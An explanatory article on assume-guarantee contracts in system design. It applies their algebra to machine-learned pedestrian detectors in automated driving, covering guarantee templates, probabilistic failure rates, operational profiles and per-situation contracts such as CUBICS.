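# Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

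## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and why write one for a learned component?

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one component of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee of what the component does whenever the assumption holds. A pump's datasheet does the same when it states how many litres a minute the pump moves within a given range of voltages and temperatures. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) also describes contracts as holding the information that engineers usually put in a datasheet. Contracts are most useful when several teams or companies build the parts of one system and someone needs to know, before the parts exist, whether the assembled system will work.

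A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Since 2017 safety engineers have proposed contracts for such perception functions. They took the theory from work on conventional software and electronics, where it is easiest to follow.

### From program proofs to supply chains

In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to attach logical statements to programs. A Hoare triple, written {A} c {B}, means that if property A holds before program c runs, property B holds afterwards. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the idea of a contract back to these triples through Bertrand Meyer, who built it into Eiffel, the programming language he designed.

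*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains contracts with the example of a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation is the other's benefit, and a courier who receives an oversized parcel owes the client nothing. In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. The precondition lists what the caller must ensure, and the postcondition lists what the routine must deliver. A broken precondition therefore points to a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition to a bug in the routine. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the listed obligations is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add further conditions later.

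Unlike a routine that runs and stops, a controller in a car or an aircraft keeps interacting with its surroundings, so its specification has to cover whole histories. Lamport and Abadi (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, wrote such a specification as "E implies M", where E describes the environment and M describes what the system does. *A Logical View of Composition* makes the same point, that nobody can require the environment to satisfy E, but the system has no obligations when the environment violates it. The plain implication is slightly too permissive, because it allows a history in which the system fails first and the environment violates E afterwards, so that the later violation excuses the earlier failure.

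The version that engineers now use for physical systems came out of SPEEDS, a European project on embedded systems. Aircraft and car manufacturers were buying entire subsystems from suppliers and finding mistakes late, during integration, which caused delays and large extra costs. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) was written to divide responsibility precisely along that supply chain. Its theory is general enough to cover timing, safety and continuous physical motion as well as software logic. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) is a monograph that later brought together this and related theories.

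### The algebra

In the theory, a behaviour is one complete history of the system, with a value for every variable at every moment. A component M is the set of behaviours it allows, and an assertion is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion, such as "the temperature stays below 80 degrees". When two components are connected, only the behaviours that both allow can occur, so the combined system is the intersection of their sets.

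A contract is a pair of assertions (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. Component M satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Behaviours outside A do not count against M at all. An equivalent condition is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A.

This second form shows that two contracts can look different and still accept exactly the same components. Under the assumption of daylight, for example, the guarantees "detect at 60 metres" and "detect at 60 metres, or else it is night" make the same demand. Saturation removes the ambiguity by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, the largest guarantee that leaves the demand unchanged. The other definitions depend on this step, so all contracts in the formulas below are saturated. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which presents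 a software tool of the same name for computing with contracts, gives longer versions of the formulas that work without saturation.

A contract is consistent when some implementation can exist, which for a saturated contract means that G is not empty. For example, a contract that assumes nothing and requires a warning light to be both on and off at the same time is inconsistent. A contract is compatible when some environment can exist for the component, which means that A is not empty. A contract that assumes full daylight and complete darkness at the same moment is therefore incompatible. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) formulates both checks as optimisation problems.

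Refinement settles when one contract can replace another. Contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) refines C₂ = (A₂, G₂), written C₁ ≼ C₂, when

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂.

A replacement contract refines the old one if it assumes no more about the environment and guarantees at least as much. It then accepts every environment the old contract accepted, and every component that satisfies it also satisfies the old contract. Benveniste and colleagues called this relation "dominance". A new sensor that has a longer range but needs a cleaner lens does not refine the old one, because it assumes more about its environment.

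Composition derives the contract of an assembly from the contracts of its parts:

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, since both parts must keep their guarantees. The combined assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂, because each part belongs to the other's surroundings and can supply some of what the other needs. The extra term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) accounts for this by adding the behaviours in which at least one part breaks its own contract. The outside world need not rule these out, because the parts' suppliers already have.

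The quotient runs composition backwards. Suppose a buyer has a system contract C₁ and has already chosen a part with contract C₂. What should the buyer ask of the missing part? Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, state the answer, which Incer Romeo and co-workers first derived:

C₁ / C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)).

A contract C for the new part is suitable exactly when it refines this quotient, because C₂ ⊗ C ≼ C₁ holds if and only if C ≼ C₁ / C₂. To see why refinement is sufficient, suppose both the chosen part and the new part allow some behaviour. If it lies outside A₁, the system contract places no requirement on it. If it lies inside A₁, it also lies in G₂, because the chosen part keeps its guarantee, and so it meets the quotient's assumption. The quotient's guarantee then places it in G₁ ∩ A₂. The new part must therefore help deliver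 the guarantee the buyer wanted, G₁, and also preserve the conditions under which the chosen part works, A₂. Damera and colleagues stress that hand-written requirements tend to omit the second obligation.

A component can also have several contracts at once. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit backed up by a monitoring unit. One contract assumes that the control unit is healthy and guarantees the normal output. Another assumes that the monitoring unit is healthy and guarantees a safe shutdown if the control unit fails. Once both contracts are saturated, their conjunction takes the union of their assumptions and the intersection of their guarantees, so it assumes only that the two units do not fail together.

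### A range sensor and a braking controller

In a simple example without machine learning, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Each approach is one behaviour, and three variables describe it: the light (day or night), the distance r at which the sensor first reports the obstacle, and the outcome (the car stops short of the obstacle or hits it).

The sensor's contract assumes daylight and guarantees r ≥ 60 m. The braking controller's contract assumes r ≥ 50 m and guarantees that the car stops short. The manufacturer requires the car to stop short in daylight.

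The parts fit together because a detection at 60 metres or more is also a detection at 50 metres or more. The composition formula gives the same result. The resulting assumption contains the daylight approaches with r ≥ 50 m, from A₁ ∩ A₂, and also those with r < 60 m, because only a sensor that violates its contract could produce them. These two sets cover every daylight approach.

The distance r is internal to the car, so the manufacturer wants to remove it from the final contract. Benveniste and colleagues remove an internal variable by keeping only the surroundings that satisfy the assumption for every value of the variable, and the outcomes that satisfy the guarantee for at least one value. The resulting contract has the assumption "it is day" and the guarantee "by day, the car stops short", which is exactly the manufacturer's requirement.

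Suppose a purchasing department replaces the sensor with a cheaper one that guarantees only r ≥ 45 m in daylight. The new sensor's contract is consistent and compatible, and the sensor may satisfy it. But the new contract does not refine the old one, because its guarantee allows a larger set of behaviours and is therefore weaker. The table shows how the contracts apply to four approaches.

| Approach | 60 m sensor contract | 45 m sensor contract | Controller contract | Manufacturer's requirement |
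|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, r = 62 m, stops | kept | kept | kept | met |
| Day, r = 55 m, hits | broken | kept | broken | violated |
| Day, r = 47 m, hits | broken | kept | kept | violated |
| Night, r = 20 m, hits | kept | kept | kept | not applicable |

The third row is dangerous because, with the cheaper sensor, both suppliers have kept their contracts and the car has still hit the obstacle. The manufacturer can find this gap with the algebra, without a crash. The composed assumption no longer contains the daylight approaches with r between 45 and 50 metres where the car stops or hits the obstacle. When the manufacturer now removes r, no lighting condition remains for which every value of r is acceptable, so the assumption is empty and the assembly is incompatible.

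To find out what sensor to buy instead, the manufacturer can take the quotient of its requirement by the controller's contract. The result is a contract that guarantees r ≥ 50 m, assuming daylight and a controller that keeps its own contract. The 60-metre sensor's contract refines this one, but the 45-metre sensor's does not. The manufacturer could also keep the cheap sensor and lower the car's top speed until the controller needs only 45 metres. That weakens the controller's assumption, so its new contract refines the original one.

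In the last row of the table, the car hits the obstacle at night, but nobody has broken a contract because the manufacturer did not ask for a guarantee that covers night driving.

Narter and colleagues work through a version of the problem in which the contracts also cover time. A supervisor must command a stop when an obstacle is within 10 metres and slow a moving car when it is between 10 and 15 metres. The vehicle's contract assumes, among other things, that a stop command comes with a commanded speed of zero, and guarantees that the vehicle follows the commanded speed to within 0.5 m/s. Their software derives the contract of the whole chain and removes the internal signals, like r in the example above.

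### Loops

Real systems often contain loops, in which a controller affects the sensor data it relies on. Damera and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose perception system reports people's positions within a stated error only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. The controller uses those positions and also decides how fast the robot turns. A controller that passes every test with an idealised sensor can therefore still make its own position data unreliable by turning the real robot too fast.

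Loops also create a logical problem. Suppose two cars each guarantee to stay in their lane as long as the other does. If both swerve, neither has broken its contract. *Composing Specifications* acknowledges that the reasoning behind composition is circular here, because the assumptions are proved from guarantees that hold only under those assumptions. *Conjoining Specifications* fixes this by requiring each guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than its assumption, so neither car can be the first to swerve. This stronger condition also prevents a car's violation from being excused by the other car's later one.

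Not every component can meet that stronger condition, so other researchers look for loops and avoid them. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study networks whose overall requirement is a list of local ones. They prove that the local contracts together guarantee the overall requirement exactly when each part's specification guarantees what its neighbours assume about it and no chain of breakable assumptions forms a loop. Pacti conservatively rejects any composition of two components that drive each other's inputs when both contracts make assumptions about those inputs.

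### What changes when the component is learned

If the manufacturer replaces the range sensor with a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians, it still wants to know whether the detector and the brakes fit together. A contract still looks like the right tool, but its assumptions and guarantees are much harder to specify.

The range sensor's guarantee was a single inequality, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, which is largely why the detector has to be trained. Developers collect images, people label them, and training adjusts the network until its output agrees with the labels. Part of the specification is therefore in the data. Whether a person on a scooter or a child half hidden by a parked van counts as a pedestrian may depend on the labelling instructions and on which streets the collection vehicle drove. By Meyer's standard these are hidden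 clauses. The detector may work well only in conditions that were well represented in the data, and the buyer cannot tell this from its interface, which takes in an image and returns a list of boxes.

Learned components also still make errors after training, however much data they are trained on. Satisfaction in the sense of M ∩ A ⊆ G is all or nothing, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand fails a contract to find every pedestrian, just as a useless detector does. A contract could guarantee an error rate instead, but a rate is a property of a collection of behaviours and can't be checked on a single one. Incer Romeo notes that the standard theory covers only requirements that can be checked on each behaviour separately, and he extends it with hypercontracts, which he says cover the properties used in machine learning. More modestly, Li and colleagues write probabilities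 directly into the assumption and the guarantee, as in "this quantity stays below its limit with probability at least p". They see a growing need for this as autonomous vehicles rely more on machine learning. Probabilities do, however, make it harder to work out what several components guarantee together.

The evidence changes too. Damera and colleagues point out that a sample of a component's behaviours cannot establish a claim about all of them, so they instead bound the probability of a violation under the distribution of operating conditions. The argument must then include that distribution.

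The remaining difficulty is describing the surroundings. For the range sensor, "daylight" was enough. A camera-based detector may also depend on low sun, wet asphalt, dirt on the lens, the colour of a coat or an advertisement with a life-size figure on it, and no such list is complete. Engineers use two partial descriptions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, for example motorways by day in dry weather or light rain. The operational profile is the probability distribution over those conditions and over the inputs the system meets in use. Two taxi fleets can have the same ODD but very different profiles if one of them works mostly at night.

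The detector will still fail under some conditions inside the ODD. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the intended function itself, as opposed to a fault in hardware or code. A network that rarely recognises people in wheelchairs has one even if its hardware and code work correctly. The insufficiency can stay harmless for years, until a triggering condition, such as a wheelchair user crossing in front of the car at dusk, leads to hazardous behaviour. Contracts for conventional components deal mostly with faults and misuse, but a contract for a learned component must also cover errors that occur when the component is working as built.

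These difficulties make a contract for a learned component less tidy than the algebra suggests, but they are also the reason to write one. Developers retrain networks often, and each retrained network is in effect a new component. If only the people who tuned the braking controller against the previous network know what the controller requires, developers must redo the whole safety assessment after each update. With a written contract, they need to check only whether the new network still satisfies the guarantee under the same assumption.

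The contract fits naturally into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe. For a car with a learned pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car does not endanger pedestrians within its operational design domain (ODD). The argument divides this into smaller claims about the detector, the brakes and the driver's role. The detector's guarantee is one of these claims and needs evidence from tests and analysis. The detector's assumption needs separate support from the people who choose the camera, keep the lens clean and decide where the car may drive.

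## What does the contract of a learned perception function say?

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, proposed contracts for learned components with a particular one in mind, a neural network that finds objects in camera images for a self-driving car's collision-avoidance system. They expected the first learned components in production cars to do narrow jobs like this one. A network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would need a requirement such as "avoid collisions", which would be hard to measure on the network alone. They also expected manufacturers to train the network before release and install the same copy in every car. If each car's network kept learning on the road, the earlier test results would soon no longer apply to it.

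### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee is a template with four blanks, X1 to X4. X1 is the distance at which the detector must be able to locate people. X2 limits how far left or right of the true position a reported position can be. X3 limits the rate of false negatives, which are people the detector misses. X4 limits the rate of false positives, or "ghosts", which are people reported where there are none.

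All four values can vary with the car's speed or with the time to collision, which is the time until the car would reach the object if both kept their current speed and direction. X1 and X2 are limited by the sensor's range and resolution and by the width of the narrowest thing the detector has to see, for which Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann suggest an infant's legs. Developers have more control over X3 and X4. They can retrain the network, add other sensors, or change the confidence threshold for reporting an object, although changing the threshold mostly reduces either misses or ghosts by increasing the other.

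The contract also lists what has to hold for the detector to deliver this. The proposal sorts these assumptions into three classes:

- assumptions about the operational profile, such as which types of object occur in the environment and how often;
- assumptions about the inputs, such as a camera resolution high enough to detect people from 100 metres;
- assumptions about the performance potential of machine learning, such as that the chosen type of network can reach the required performance with the right settings and training data.

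In the assurance case, the contract supports the top claim, G1, that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. A separate argument covers hardware faults and ordinary software errors. G1 has five sub-goals, each addressing one cause of functional insufficiencies.

| Sub-goal | What the developers must show | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | Critical situations are rare or too dangerous to record, so the network learns them badly |
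| G3 | The detector copes with distributional shift, a change in what it meets in use | Pedestrians' appearance changes, or drivers behave differently around self-driving cars |
| G4 | The detector behaves uniformly across critical types of situation | Two images that look the same to a person produce different results, both with high confidence |
| G5 | Differences between the training computer and the car do no harm | The car's image filters or buffers differ from those used in training |
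| G6 | The detector copes with changes to the vehicle around it | A new lens or mounting height degrades detection, and the regression tests do not reveal it |

G3 and G6 do not fit easily with a contract. A strict contract guarantees nothing about the detector's behaviour once the traffic or the camera departs from the assumption, yet these sub-goals require the detector to keep working. For each foreseeable change, such as a new camera lens, the developers must either widen the assumption to include it and show that the guarantee still holds, or exclude it and hold whoever makes the change responsible for the consequences. G6 also includes a requirement that resembles refinement, because an updated detector must still handle every situation that the old one handled safely, even if its average performance is better. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) organises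 its approach around a similar list of weaknesses, under the name "safety concerns".

### From the vehicle to the numbers

The values in the template have to come from the car. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. Assume a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². From 50 km/h the car covers 7 metres before it starts to brake and 16 metres while braking, 23 metres in all. From 100 km/h the total is 78 metres. A detector with an X1 of 50 metres is therefore good enough for the slower car and not nearly good enough for the faster one. The formula also works backwards. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann mention a possible assumption that the car can react to a person detected only 10 metres ahead. With the same brakes and reaction time, that is true up to about 30 km/h.

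In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) considered a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight. They derived three requirements on the detector from one on the whole vehicle, that it must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must identify people on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, it must not miss anyone in more than one frame out of five, and it must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

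They justified the 50 metres by assuming a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by roughly 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and needs only about 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in those three seconds without braking. The other 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, may be useful for recognising the person and reacting, but the derivation gives no purpose for them. The error, if it is one, is on the safe side. It could still lead a manufacturer to reject an adequate detector, and readers can spot it only because the reasoning behind the number is written down.

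*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapted these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians on rural roads and runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether each object is a pedestrian. The vehicle must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To brake when it should, SMIRK must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below 4 seconds. To avoid braking when it shouldn't, it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. The table compares the resulting numbers with those for the crossing.

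| Blank in the template | Crossing | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| X1, distance | 50 m | 80 m for most requirements, 50 m for the false-negative rate |
| X2, position | within 50 cm | within 50 cm |
| X3, misses | at most 1 frame in 5 | at most 7%; also, in 99% of five-frame sequences, at most 1 frame missed |
| X4, ghosts | not set | at most 0.1% per image |

Both columns allow one missed frame in five, but the crossing car's camera takes 30 images a second and SMIRK's video feed supplies 10. Five frames therefore last a sixth of a second for the crossing car and half a second for SMIRK. At 60 km/h, a car moves about 3 metres in the shorter time and 8 metres in the longer, so a requirement that is justified at one frame rate may not be justified in a system with another.

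SMIRK's limit on misses within five-frame sequences is also stricter than its limit on the average miss rate. If a detector misses 7% of frames and the misses are independent, about 96% of five-frame sequences contain at most one miss, short of the required 99%. The miss rate would have to drop to about 3% to meet that requirement. Real misses tend to cluster, because whatever hides a person in one frame is usually still there in the next, and an average rate does not show this clustering.

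Rates also depend on how testers count. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) lists decisions that affect the count, including how to treat partly hidden people, which areas around the car matter for safety and when a detection matches a labelled person. As Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, testers usually decide whether there is a match by dividing the area where the detected and labelled boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, then comparing the result with a threshold. If the result is 0.45, the person counts as detected under a threshold of 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 produces both a missed person and a false detection. A guarantee that gives X3 is therefore incomplete unless it also states the matching rule.

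The numbers in the contract come from the vehicle, so a detector's rank on a public benchmark is weak evidence of whether it is suitable. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, points out that the best available method may still not be good enough, while one with lower average performance may be safe if it meets the requirements.

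### What the guarantee leaves to the rest of the car

Each number in the guarantee depends on how another part of the car performs. The 23 metres for a car at 50 km/h depends on a deceleration of 6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian even if the detector meets its contract by reporting them at 23 metres.

The contract also places obligations on the planner, which decides what the car does next. Gauerhof and colleagues can allow an occasional missed frame because the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last only one frame. They can allow a 50 cm error only if the planner leaves at least that much extra room around each person.

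Other sensors have to make up for the remaining errors. Suppose the manufacturer can tolerate one missed pedestrian in 10,000 and the camera-based detector misses one in 100. The radar must then catch 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera misses. This may be much harder than catching 99 of 100 pedestrians in general, because the same bush can hide a person from both sensors. In SMIRK, by contrast, the network assesses only objects that the radar has already found on a collision course, which makes a ghost rate of 0.1% per image easier to accept. If the network examined every image in full, at 10 images a second, that rate would mean one ghost every 100 seconds.

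The derivation also depends on the driver. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver has a good chance of braking in time if the system misses a pedestrian, but almost no chance of counteracting sudden braking for something that isn't there. This assumption is reasonable for SMIRK, which is a driver-assistance system. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so the 7% figure would need a new justification.

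The detector can find people without good brakes or an attentive driver, but these conditions determine whether finding people at the specified distance is enough to keep them safe. The quotient from the previous section formalises this by giving the detector a contract whose assumption includes the other parts' guarantees. A detector that works whatever the brakes do assumes less, so its contract can still refine the quotient. But the manufacturer must record what the derivation assumed about the brakes. Otherwise, it may later fit cheaper tyres without realising that X1 has to increase.

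### From a rule to a probability

In 2019 Burton and Gauerhof, now with three colleagues, turned the contract into a formula. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, begin with the strictest possible demand, that the trained model M gives the result required by the specification S on every input i, so that M(i) = S(i). They then relax it in two ways. Only inputs that satisfy the assumption A count, and the output has to satisfy only the guarantee G. In the notation of Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, the condition reads

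for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

This formula is the condition M ∩ A ⊆ G from the previous section, applied to a component that turns one input into one output. The guarantee refers to the input as well as the output because the same list of boxes can be right for one image and wrong for another. The component violates the contract if even one input satisfies A but produces an output that violates G, so testers can search for such an input.

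Testers will almost certainly find an image for which a pedestrian detector violates the condition, and even if they did not, they could not check every possible image. The condition therefore has to become a probability, which also makes the role of the rates X3 and X4 clearer. G can require the detector to find everybody within X1 in a given image, and the tolerated failure rate can then limit how often G may be violated. This rate per image differs from the rate per person. If an image shows ten people and the detector finds each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it finds all ten in only about 90% of such images. If the guarantee concerns missed frames in a row, each input i has to be a short video sequence.

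The 2019 formula for this step requires G to hold with at least a target probability for each input that satisfies A. A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so the probability for a single image is either 0 or 1. Taken literally, then, the formula with any target above 0 again requires G to hold for every input that satisfies A. Burton and colleagues' explanation in words is more useful because it refers to the probability of meeting the contract over the whole set of inputs that satisfy A.

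There are two ways to attach such a probability to A and G, and they can give very different numbers. P(A ⇒ G) is the probability that the implication is true, counting every run in which A is false as a success. P(G | A) is the probability that G holds among only those runs in which A holds. The two are related by

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A) · (1 − P(G | A)).

Suppose A holds in 1% of runs and the detector violates G in half of those. Then P(A ⇒ G) is 99.5%, while P(G | A) is 50%. If a second detector's assumption holds in 99% of runs and it violates G in 0.5% of those, its P(A ⇒ G) and P(G | A) are both 99.5%. The second detector is clearly better, because its contract gives the buyer an assured result in 98.5% of all runs, compared with 0.5% for the first.

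Burton uses the conditional probability P(G | A), and calls the lowest value that the system can tolerate the acceptance criterion. Someone who knows contract theory can easily use P(A ⇒ G) mistakenly, because saturation replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, which has that probability. The replacement is harmless when a component must satisfy its contract without exception. But when the contract is probabilistic, a supplier could raise the figure by adding restrictions to the assumption, and a detector whose assumption never held would score 100%.

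P(G | A) breaks the ordinary rule that one contract can replace another if it assumes less and guarantees at least as much. Suppose it rains in 10% of runs, and a detector meets its guarantee in 99.9% of dry runs and 91% of wet ones, which is 99% of all runs. A buyer who needs 99% in rain might accept a contract for 99% over all weather, since it has a weaker assumption and the same guarantee, but would get only 91% in rain. P(A ⇒ G) does not have this problem, since narrowing A can only raise it, but a supplier can therefore inflate it by narrowing A.

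Calculating P(G | A) requires knowing how likely each input is in operation. Burton concedes that nobody can know this perfectly for a task like driving, so he instead uses a measured failure rate, which is the number of tested inputs that satisfy A but violate G, divided by the number that satisfy A. This rate weights every tested input equally, so it approximates the real failure rate only if each kind of situation appears in the tests about as often as it does on the road.

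### Which assumptions concern the environment?

In contract theory, an assumption restricts the component's environment. Whether the assumption holds must depend on the environment and not on the component, so that someone other than the component's supplier can take responsibility for meeting it. Some items in the three classes do not fit this definition.

Assumptions about inputs come closest to ordinary contract assumptions. Camera resolution, lens distortion and sensor noise are properties of parts outside the network, and the camera supplier can guarantee them in its own contract. The example in the 2017 proposal needs rewording, though, because it assumes that the resolution is *sufficient* to detect people from 100 metres with the required accuracy, which depends partly on the network. If the network misses someone at 90 metres, its supplier could blame the resolution and the camera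 supplier could blame the network. An assumption of, say, 1280 by 960 pixels with a stated field of view would settle who is responsible, because the network's supplier would then have to show that this resolution is enough.

The operational profile describes the environment, but only part of it fits into A(i). A single input can show whether the contract covers a type of object, but not whether cyclists make up 2% or 20% of road users. In Burton's version of the formula, these frequencies are part of the probability distribution used to calculate P(G | A), while A selects the inputs that count. If the fleet moves to a city with many more cyclists, every input may still satisfy A while P(G | A) falls below the acceptance criterion. The contract therefore has to state the distribution separately.

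The performance potential of machine learning is not an assumption about the environment, because no street, weather or camera setting can make a particular type of network able to learn the task. If it were part of A, the contract would require the detector to find pedestrians only if a detector of this type can find them. If the network then failed because the supplier had chosen an unsuitable architecture, A would be false, and the supplier would still have met the contract.

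The closest idea to performance potential in contract theory is consistency, which requires that some implementation of the contract can exist. Performance potential also requires that at least one of the networks the developers can train is such an implementation. This is a claim about the supplier's own choices, and the supplier should have to support it with evidence.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann introduced all three classes as typical assumptions for an assurance case, where an assumption can be anything taken as given in the argument. The problem is putting the same list into a contract. The later papers separate the two more clearly. Burton and colleagues ask for one argument that the assumptions about the operational design domain and the interfaces to other components are valid, and another that the training process and the choice of model lead to a function that meets its requirements.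 Burton's 2022 paper goes further and treats a justification of the chosen approach's "inherent potential" as an essential part of the safety argument.

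## Why must the contract state how often each situation occurs?

The operational profile gives the frequency of each condition in the operational design domain (ODD). Without these frequencies, nobody can work out how many people a detector will miss, because it misses a larger share of them in some conditions than in others.

The idea comes from conventional software. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described an operational profile as a quantitative picture of how people will use a system, and recommended dividing testing time in proportion to use. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used functions will have had the most testing, and the software will be about as reliable as the available time allowed. Musa (1999) gave the example of Fone Follower, a telephone product. Voice calls to customers without a pager make up 35% of its operations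 (18% answered, 17% unanswered), and fax calls make up 15%.

Testing in proportion to use means running few tests in rare conditions. If fog makes up 1% of use, only about 10 of every 1,000 tests of a pedestrian detector will be in fog, where the detector may perform worst. The US National Academies say that a description of how people use a system must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones, each with its frequency. Once developers know the frequencies, they can test as much as they like in fog and correct the results for its rarity afterwards.

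### One detector, two fleets

Divide the ODD into situations s₁, …, sₖ so that every case falls into exactly one of them. Each failure then also belongs to exactly one situation, and the overall probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of failing in s₁, failing in s₂ and so on. Each of these is the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of failure within it:

P(failure) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) · P(failure | sᵢ).

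The first factor is the operational profile, and the second describes the detector. The measured failure rate in the previous section was reliable only if each kind of situation appeared in the tests about as often as it does on the road. With this formula, testers can measure the detector's performance in each situation separately and apply the road frequencies later.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) measured one camera-based detector's recall, the share of labelled people it finds, in different weather and light. The table applies three of those measurements to two invented fleets. Fleet A works mostly on clear days, while fleet B works in a wetter and foggier region.

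| Situation | Recall | Share of people met, fleet A | Share of people met, fleet B | Misses per 10,000 people, fleet A | Misses per 10,000 people, fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.650 | 90% | 60% | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| Rainy night | 0.581 | 9% | 30% | 377 | 1,257 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 0.250 | 1% | 10% | 75 | 750 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 3,602 | 4,107 |

Overall recall is about 0.64 for fleet A and 0.59 for fleet B. Both fleets use the same network in the same ODD, but a guarantee of "recall of at least 0.62" holds only for fleet A.

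Fog accounts for about 70% of the lost recall, even though fleet B's share of encounters in fog is only 9 percentage points higher than fleet A's, while its share on rainy nights is 21 points higher. A small error in the profile therefore matters most in situations where the detector's performance differs most from its performance elsewhere.

The best detector for a manufacturer to buy can also depend on the profile. Suppose a competing detector has a recall of 0.64 on clear days, 0.60 on rainy nights and 0.50 in fog. Fleet A would do slightly better with the original, which finds 64.0% of people, compared with 63.5% for the competitor. Fleet B would do better with the competitor, which finds 61.4%, compared with 58.9% for the original.

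The shares must use the same unit as the failure rates. Recall is a rate per person, so the profile must give the share of people the cars meet in each situation, not the share of driving hours. If 10% of the hours are foggy but only half as many people are out in fog, about 5% of the people the cars meet are in fog, so weather records alone would give fog too much weight.

### A contract for each situation

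Herd and colleagues propose CUBICS, a method that keeps a separate contract for each situation. They designed it for components that run in shadow mode. In this mode, a component runs inside a real car and engineers record its outputs, but the outputs do not control anything. Every recorded success or failure is therefore evidence about the component, gathered without putting anyone at risk.

Engineers first choose context dimensions, such as rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time of day (day or night). Each combination of values is a situation, so these three dimensions give eight situations. Each situation has its own contract, in which the assumption is a belief about how likely the component is to be operating in that situation and the guarantee is a belief about how likely it is to behave safely there. The assumption is a matter of degree, whereas in the basic theory a behaviour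 either meets it or doesn't.

CUBICS expresses both as subjective opinions. For a yes-or-no claim, an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures they are

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

The constant W determines how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty, and Herd and colleagues set it to 2. With no evidence at all, u is 1. An opinion also has a base rate a, the probability that someone would give the claim before seeing any evidence. The expected probability is

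E = b + a·u,

so the base rate matters less as the uncertainty shrinks. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W.

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people and missed 17. That gives b = 5/24, d = 17/24 and u = 2/24. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall is 0.25, slightly above the observed recall of 5/22 = 0.227. The corresponding Beta distribution puts 95% of its probability between about 0.10 and 0.44.

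A context dimension can have more than two values. Weather, for example, can be clear, rainy, snowy or foggy. An opinion then has one belief for each value, W usually equals the number of values, and the curve becomes a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta. CUBICS multiplies the opinions about the dimensions to get an opinion about each situation. It then weights each situation's guarantee by how likely that situation is to get one overall guarantee. The expected value of this guarantee is the same kind of sum as in the two-fleet example. The overall opinion also includes the uncertainty about each situation's guarantee and about how often each situation occurs.

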